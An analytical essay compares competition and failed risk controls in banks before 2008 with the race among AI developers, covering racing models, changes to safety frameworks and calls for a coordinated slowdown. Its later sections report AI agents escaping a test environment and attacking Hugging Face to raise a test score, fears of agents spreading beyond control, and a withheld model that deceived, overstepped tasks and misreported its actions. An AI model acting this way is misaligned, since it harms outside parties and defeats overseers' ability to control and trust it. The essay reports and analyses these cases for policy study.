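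Cause and effect are harder to establish. Lenient lenders might have attracted more applicants, for example, rather than become lenient because applications rose. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only the growth in applications that they could predict from people moving into an area, and got a similar result. They had no equally good test for the effect of new lenders, though they found that past refusal rates hardly predicted which areas new lenders would enter. When Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) published the final version, they emphasised growing demand for loans, and the abstract no longer mentioned new lenders. The finding about growth in applications is probably more secure than the one about new lenders.

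Lenders also had less to lose from competing for volume if they could sell the loans. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) tested whether being able to sell loans made lenders careless. Investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with a credit score of at least 620. A borrower who scores 620 hardly differs from one who scores 619, so if their loans perform very differently, the lender has probably treated them differently.

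Their sample covered more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little proof of income, more than twice as many securitised loans lay just above the cutoff as just below it. The loans just above it should have been very slightly safer, but they tended to default more often within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5 per cent. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because the loans were easier to sell.

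Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, objected that this sample contained only securitised loans, so it could not show whether a loan's chance of being securitised jumped at a credit score of 620. In records that also included loans the lenders had kept, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not. They attribute the jumps to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac telling lenders in the 1990s to look harder at applicants with low scores, and to lenders building the cutoff into their software. On this account, lenders checked borrowers less above 620 whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

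Keys and his co-authors replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in a separate market from Wall Street, and that mixing the two hid the jump. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18 per cent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern in mortgages too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) included bank-held loans as well and still found weaker checks on subprime borrowers with little proof of income. A 2017 review of the research, *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization*, suggests that the problem may have been visibly riskier loans more than securitisation itself.

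Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the stronger argument about the cutoff, although that does not prove securitisation harmless. Their account is also mildly encouraging for regulators, because in it two powerful buyers persuaded many competing lenders to adopt the same check.

### The music and the dancing

Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, made the most famous remark about competition before the crisis in a July 2007 interview with the Financial Times: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about lending to private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, and denying that Citigroup was pulling back, though people often quote the remark as a comment on mortgages. According to Time, he expected the boom to end at some point but thought there was too much money available for the subprime trouble to disrupt it.

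Two weeks after Prince's remark, the Financial Times reported that banks had failed to sell about $20 billion of debt from the buyouts of Chrysler and Alliance Boots and had to keep the loans, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on State of LBO Finance* (2007). Prince lost his job that November after Citigroup announced $11 billion of new write-downs, according to CNNMoney. Those losses came mainly from mortgage securities, which may be why people remember the remark as being about mortgages.

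Prince defended himself at a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing in April 2010. He testified that no bank could credibly withdraw from buyout lending on its own, and that he had therefore suggested that regulators tighten standards for all banks at once. The commission's vice-chairman compared him to "a lemming", according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010).

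Prince's remark describes a prisoner's dilemma from the point of view of someone in it. But he had an obvious interest in blaming the industry instead of himself, and in the 2007 interview, as reported, he expressed no wish for stricter rules. His explanation also doesn't cover the CDO tranches that did Citigroup the most damage, which the bank kept because it thought they were safe. The remark is good evidence that bankers felt competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the crisis.

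### Does competition make banks riskier?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that a bank protected from competition has a valuable business to lose, so it avoids big risks. When deregulation let in competitors, that value shrank and big risks became more attractive, especially because the government insured deposits. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

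John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged the view that competition makes banks riskier in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). A bank with few competitors charges high interest, which leaves borrowers with little profit from a safe project and tempts them to try something riskier. When competition lowers interest rates, borrowers take fewer risks and fewer of them default.

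Both effects can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that lower interest rates also reduce a bank's income from good loans, which it needs to cover losses on bad ones. In their model, more competition can make banks safer when there are very few of them, but makes them riskier once the market is competitive. The typical metropolitan area studied by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues had around 225 mortgage lenders, so subprime lending was probably well past the point where more competition makes lenders safer.

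Having only a handful of frontier AI developers is less reassuring than it might seem. Boyd and De Nicoló's effect depends on interest rates changing what borrowers do, and lower prices do not make AI models safer in any comparable way. Keeley's argument applies more readily, because an AI company with a profitable future has more to lose from an accident than one running out of money. But no company can lose more than it is worth, so even a very valuable developer has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost the public far more.

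### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

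A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, even its own, so that each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

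s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two competing teams are completely safe, but five competing teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and so run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The model has other formulas for teams that know more.

| Chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
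| Teams know only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Teams know everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams take bigger risks when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent for five teams that know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects.

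The model simplifies the competition between AI developers. In it, the winner takes everything, whereas several AI companies now sell competing products. Safety only slows a team down, although in practice a company with an unreliable AI system can also lose customers. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to one another's restraint.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) each divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though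 each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with different mathematics and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

Giving every firm more money and computing power always speeds up the race. When there are fewer firms than that critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to a slower, safer approach, if they believe the commitment.

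*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how competing firms might stop advancing a risky technology. In its model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. A firm that stops can keep selling what it has built. If its rival has stopped, a firm continues while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the risk. It would accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster this month for a lasting 3 per cent increase in profit, but not for a 1 per cent increase. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm is willing to stop as long as the other does too.

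This is an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if the other behaved well. If both firms can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the danger point. If they find out too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both may continue until disaster strikes. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

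Fudenberg and Koh find transparency mostly helpful, because a firm that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop as well. Armstrong and colleagues find it harmful, but they consider information about rivals' progress, and a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. So an inspector who can confirm that a developer has slowed down is probably more useful than a public ranking of the best models.

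Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or the critical number of firms, so these models cannot predict how likely a disaster is. They are more useful for showing which conditions would make restraint work.

### What happened to the developers' promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also said it would adjust the requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

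This makes some sense. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks. The reasoning is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one uncontrolled model doesn't make a second one harmless. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The clause permits such a decline but is not evidence that one has happened.

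Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The commitment dated from its original framework of September 2023. Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised regular reports on risk and a published plan for safety work, and kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

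The main argument closely resembles Prince's testimony that no bank could withdraw alone. It assumes that a pause by one company would not slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it might, if the others believed the company's promise to pause. But a company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did after less than two and a half years, so rivals never had much reason to rely on such a promise.

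These changes are among the clearest signs that competition affects AI safety policy, because the companies gave their rivals' behaviour as a reason. But the frameworks show what developers promised, unlike mortgage refusal rates, which measure what lenders did. A developer could weaken its promises and still test its models more thoroughly than before.

### Calls to slow down together

The heads of two leading developers have said they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a pause that all the leading developers could verify. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon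 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the proposal was genuine, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, and said Elon Musk would never agree to one.

The mood changed that summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

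In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one signatory, OpenAI safety researcher Leo Gao, as describing a "deadly race".

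Industry leaders wanted different things, however. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists three proposals from the same month. Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that openly available models would help people defend themselves, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models.

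In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over computers across the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two would be valuable because researchers could learn far more about safety from current models than from those of 2023.

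Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

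Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. That counts against the prediction that Musk would never cooperate, although praising a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Karpf himself accepted that Amodei's concern was probably sincere, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He thought the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

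Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its call for common rules. A leader might want rules that hold back its rivals, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can also want common rules to free themselves from pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's actions before any rule exists are better evidence. Anthropic had accepted outside scrutiny but had not agreed to slow down alone.

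### Competing to be safer

Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

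This is plausible, especially because skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of a developer's habits than the public can. But Amodei gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's success. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole industry.

Mortgage lenders faced similar pressure. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders adopted stricter checks because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, their largest customers, insisted on them. The checks were easy to specify and to build into software, and a lender that ignored them risked losing those customers. Few customers of an AI company have that much influence, and many would rather have a more capable model now than a safer one next year. Pressure from recruits probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that take the company little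 time. Slowing down takes time by definition, and Amodei wants legislation to require it, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

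## Why internal risk managers did not stop the banks

Banks under pressure to match their rivals still employ risk managers to object to investments that are too dangerous. The largest banks had hundreds of them before 2008, and some measured the danger quite accurately. The banks made the losing investments anyway, sometimes because executives overruled the risk managers and sometimes because the risk managers had made the same mistake as everyone else.

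### What a risk department could do

After Lehman Brothers failed, a bankruptcy court asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes a risk department of about 450 people that many in the industry considered among the best. Some sat on the trading floors beside the traders they monitored. Others checked the formulas traders used to value securities, or tracked how much Lehman would lose if a trading partner could not pay.

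The risk department relied mainly on limits. Senior managers and the board decided how much the firm was willing to lose, and the risk staff worked out each day how much it could lose. If a trading desk went over its limit, it was supposed to sell something or get permission from somebody senior. A risk manager could object to a trade and report a breach to the board, but the chief executive could overrule the objection.

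Lehman's most important limit covered what it called risk appetite, the amount it was prepared to lose in a year from falling markets, unpaid debts and sudden events while still making an acceptable profit. Lehman also calculated value at risk, using a 95 per cent probability internally and 99 per cent for regulators. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed the 95 per cent figure on about 12 days, and the figure does not measure how large those losses might be.

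Refusing trades is hard to do well, because a correct refusal usually looks like a mistake. Suppose a deal has a 90 per cent chance of earning $10 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $120 million. On average it loses $3 million, so the risk manager should refuse it. But nine times out of ten the deal would have made money, and the traders will remember the $10 million they missed. If the risk manager refuses three independent deals like this, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three refusals will look wrong. In a boom the chance is higher, because most deals succeed together.

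### How Lehman moved its limits

Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that Lehman's models had calculated the firm's risk accurately and shown that it was over its limits, and that its managers responded by changing the limits.

In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings. It was the firm's largest single investment, and everyone involved could see beforehand that it would push Lehman over its risk limits. Lehman committed to the deal and then raised the limits. It exceeded them again for much of the second half of the year, and in December it raised them once more. The firm-wide limit rose from $2.3 billion in 2006 to $4 billion by the end of 2007. Valukas concluded that Archstone was one of the investments that brought Lehman down, and that Lehman would not have made the investment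 if it had followed its own rules.

Lehman had other controls, which the examiner's report describes as layers that reinforced one another. Most of them failed too.

| Control | What Lehman did |
|---|---|
| Limit on the whole firm's risk | Raised it after exceeding it |
| Limit on the size of a single deal | Stopped applying it in late 2006, and had committed to about 30 oversized deals by July 2007 |
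| Stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis | Left out commercial property and other risky assets |
| Reserve of cash and easily sold assets | Counted assets it had already pledged to other banks |
| Control of the balance sheet | Moved up to $50 billion of assets off its books for a short time at the end of each quarter |

The stress tests that Lehman shared with the SEC left out some assets and showed possible losses of less than $4 billion. When staff experimented in 2008 with adding the missing assets, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion. The board might have acted differently if it had seen those figures a year earlier.

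Lehman dropped its limit on single deals because the limit had kept the firm out of profitable business, a complaint one would expect from traders in a boom. In the summer of 2007, some executives began to worry about how the firm would pay for everything it had agreed to buy. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

Lehman's five layers of control could fail together, as the loans in a mortgage pool could, because a few senior executives could loosen nearly all of them. One mistaken belief among those executives was enough to defeat the whole set. An AI developer that runs separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception has the same weakness if one person can waive all the results.

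The department was also weaker than its size suggested. It had no head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008 and no head of credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007, so both posts were vacant when Lehman agreed to the Archstone deal. In 2006 and 2007 the department reported to the head of a business line, although SEC rules required it to be independent. Valukas thought it should have reported directly to senior management, the board and the regulators.

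A better reporting line might not have saved Lehman. The board already received reports of the breaches, although some were late or lacked detail. The SEC received figures every month, but neither it nor the board forced Lehman to cut its risks.

### UBS and Washington Mutual

UBS failed in a different way, as it explained in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (April 2008). It lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007, about half of it on the most senior tranches of CDOs, which UBS considered extremely safe.

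UBS bought protection on many of these tranches, typically against the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Past price movements suggested that this was more than enough, so the bank's systems treated the tranches as fully protected and recorded their risk as zero. Suppose UBS held $1 billion of such a tranche with 4 per cent protection. If the tranche lost 30 per cent of its value, the protection would pay $40 million and UBS would lose $260 million on a holding with a recorded risk of zero. Because the holdings used up none of the traders' limits, the traders could keep buying.

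UBS had been trying to catch up with larger rivals in the bond business, so competition played a part. But its risk managers are very unlikely to have been overruled about these tranches, because they relied on the triple-A ratings too. Giving them more power to refuse trades would have done little good unless they had also checked whether the ratings were justified.

At Washington Mutual, a large American savings bank that failed in September 2008, the risk managers saw trouble. Ronald Cathcart, its chief risk officer from 2006, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2010 that colleagues excluded him from meetings as the bank's condition worsened. He said that he took his concerns to the board and the regulators, and that the chief executive dismissed him in 2008. Cathcart had his own reputation to protect, but the subcommittee also found years of internal reviews that described fraud and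 careless lending at the bank.

The three cases call for different remedies. Washington Mutual needed a risk officer whom the chief executive could not easily dismiss, and Lehman needed limits that its executives could not raise on their own. UBS needed someone to question a model that nearly everyone trusted, which is probably the hardest of the three to require by rule.

### Whether strong risk departments helped

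A few failures cannot show whether risk departments are useful, because banks whose risk departments succeeded attract less attention. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) covers a wider group of 72 American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010.

They scored each company on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score depended partly on the chief risk officer's standing, judged by whether the officer was a senior executive, ranked among the five best-paid people in the company, and earned a large amount relative to the chief executive. It also depended on the directors who oversaw risk, including their experience in finance and how often they met.

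Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by averaging each company's share-price losses over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. The pattern held over the whole period as well as in the crisis.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer. A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this problem by following the same companies over time. This accounts for permanent differences between companies, but not fully for a company becoming more cautious overall.

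Their score is still a better guide than the number of staff. Lehman was an investment bank outside the sample, but its 450 risk professionals would have added little to a score based on rank, pay and independence. People who want to judge an AI developer's safety team could ask similar questions, such as whether its head can stop a release and whether that person reports to somebody whose bonus depends on it. The size of the team, which companies like to publicise, is probably less important.

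### Did the bankers know?

People often say that bankers overrode their risk managers, which suggests that executives understood the danger and went ahead because of their bonuses or their rivals. An alternative view is that most of them expected house prices to hold and overruled warnings they thought were wrong.

Bankers' own home purchases suggest that most of them did not expect a crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, traced the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities and compared them with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover property. Managers who expected a crash would have sold a house or at least put off buying a bigger one. On average, the mortgage specialists did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some groups increased their investments in housing particularly aggressively.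 Overall, the specialists timed the market no better than the lawyers and stock analysts, who knew much less about mortgages.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that the chief executives of nearly 100 American banks had not sold off their shares before the crisis and lost more than $30 million each on average. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others, and those whose chief executives' interests were closer to their shareholders' did, if anything, slightly worse.

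Some of the best evidence comes from Lehman's own analysts. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), by the Federal Reserve economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, describes how, in August 2005, the analysts estimated the losses on a pool of subprime loans for several possible paths of house prices. In their main case prices kept rising by about 5 per cent a year, and the pool lost 5.6 per cent. In a case they called "meltdown", prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years, and the pool lost 17.1 per cent. The analysts understood quite well what a fall in prices would do, but they gave the meltdown case a probability of 5 per cent.

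An essay published by the Hoover Institution reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the banks would have survived if their executives had only been passing bad loans on to other people, and that their enormous losses look more like the result of self-deception.

Executives' losses in the crash show that they did not expect it with any certainty, but not that they thought the business was safe. A driver who speeds to reach a meeting doesn't expect to crash, but still knows that speeding is dangerous. Executives also made a great deal of money before the losses arrived. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculated that the top five executives at Lehman together took about $1 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion. They were far from ruined, though they would have been richer if their firms had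 survived.

The Hoover essay describes people who saw the danger. It calls the staff who built statistical models of mortgage defaults the "geeks" and the executives who made decisions the "suits". At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, staff warned that buying riskier mortgages threatened the companies' safety. The executives bought them anyway and put off raising extra capital because it would have diluted earnings. Large Wall Street firms also had models that showed that triple-A mortgage securities were much riskier than triple-A corporate bonds.

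According to the essay, executives were sceptical of financial models at first but later trusted them too much, particularly the models of default that supported the trade in insurance on bonds. When the crisis came, they lost all confidence in the models and helped to cause a panic. If this account is right, the executives misjudged the models rather than lied about them.

Optimism and self-interest are also hard to separate. A banker whose bonus depended on selling mortgage securities had a strong incentive to believe that house prices would keep rising. The 400 managers may have sincerely believed this when they bought their own houses, but partly because of how they were paid.

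On balance, the evidence suggests that banks kept so many mortgages mainly out of mistaken belief. The home purchases are particularly hard to explain any other way. Lehman's executives plainly knew that they were breaking their limits, but Valukas found that they did so because they expected the deals to make money. He concluded that there was no good legal claim against them for the decision. Competition and pay seem to have mattered mostly by putting optimists in charge, because after years of rising prices the optimists had made more money than the pessimists.

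Few bankers seem to have seen disaster coming and been unable to stop. This weakens one version of the pessimistic argument about AI, in which people inside a competing firm are in that position. But it supports a different worry, that firms in a competitive industry promote people who underestimate its dangers.

### AI researchers who warn of danger and carry on

Judging by their statements, leading AI researchers do not seem to underestimate the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more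 capable than any person.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He thought racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. He thought a real loss of control was entirely possible unless people acted.

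No bank executive in 2006 publicly gave odds that the bank's own products would cause a catastrophe. If Lehman's head of mortgage research had announced a 10 per cent chance that mortgages would destroy the world economy, lenders would have withdrawn their money immediately. AI companies face no such penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus that also described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

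In his September essay, Amodei gives two main reasons why people continue with work they consider so dangerous. The first is the good that AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The second is that authoritarian states may control the technology if careful companies don't build it. Anthropic was meant to be a middle way, showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

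US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the argument about rivals more bluntly in September, saying that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters."

Hubinger's position is further justified because his job is to make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company joins the race and 11 per cent if it stays out. Someone who believes this can reasonably work for the company while thinking the race is a terrible idea. But if the company's presence speeds up its competitors so much that the risk would be only 9 per cent without it, then by the same reasoning, they should leave.

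Nobody can measure differences of one percentage point in a risk like this, so people rely on judgement, and everyone at the company has a reason to prefer the first answer. AI developers most resemble the banks in this respect. Their staff may understand the danger of AI clearly and still be too optimistic about whether their own work reduces it.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Their disagreement seems to be more about what one company or person can achieve than about how risky the technology is.

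Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In reply to the broader criticism, Ball said that OpenAI was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

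The study of bankers' houses suggests testing people's sincerity by whether they give something up for what they say they believe. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. A chief scientist who writes a worried essay and keeps working gives up much less. But one resignation is far weaker evidence than the home purchases of 400 managers, and people who stay can also be sincere, for the reason Hubinger's case shows.

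If AI insiders mean what they say, better information would help less than it would have helped the banks. A convincing forecast of falling house prices would have changed what UBS did, because UBS thought it was safe. Hubinger and Pachocki would learn little from a convincing forecast of danger from AI, because they already believe the danger exists. They are asking for something that forces or allows every company to slow down together. Their openness gives governments an advantage that bank regulators lacked, since officials don't have to discover the danger for themselves.

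### Warnings and caution at OpenAI

There is more evidence about how OpenAI treats warnings from its own staff than there is for any other AI developer, and that evidence is mixed.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei nevertheless urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. According to Basu's summary, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

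OpenAI's case sounds very like Lehman's, but the likeness depends on how specific the warnings were. Lehman's executives disregarded a specific number that was over a limit they had told the SEC in writing they could not exceed. Executives can more easily dismiss a general concern in good faith, especially if their staff raise many of them. The comparison is close if the warnings at OpenAI identified the weakness that the models later exploited. If they expressed a broader fear that the company was moving too fast, executives might have ignored them for much the same reason that traders ignore a risk manager who has been wrong before.

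Other warnings concerned the protection of OpenAI's secrets from spies and criminals. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

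One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and confusing layout may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. Several former employees said they were not surprised.

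OpenAI answered that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said recent events showed the security programme working as it should, by finding risks and acting on them. The company also said that the shared code store does not hold its models' weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls.

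Both accounts could be true of different years. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Taking that many people off product work is harder to dismiss as public relations than a statement would be. But the move came after the Hugging Face incident, by which time some staff had been complaining for almost four years. Telling the board had not been enough to bring quick change, just as it had not been at Lehman.

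Caution did prevail on other occasions, such as after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models. On 26 August it published a 37-page account of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day. The public learned much less about Lehman before it went bankrupt. Valukas interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed some 35 million pages of documents, and he published his findings a year and a half after the bankruptcy.

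Lehman's executives were also alarmed in the summer of 2007, when they began to doubt that the firm could fund its commitments. Yet Lehman kept exceeding its risk limits for the rest of the year and did not systematically try to reduce its commercial property holdings until the following spring. OpenAI responded faster, but its problem was harder to overlook because its models had attacked another company, while Lehman's deals had not yet lost much money.

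OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because the company made it before any harm occurred. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking first. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

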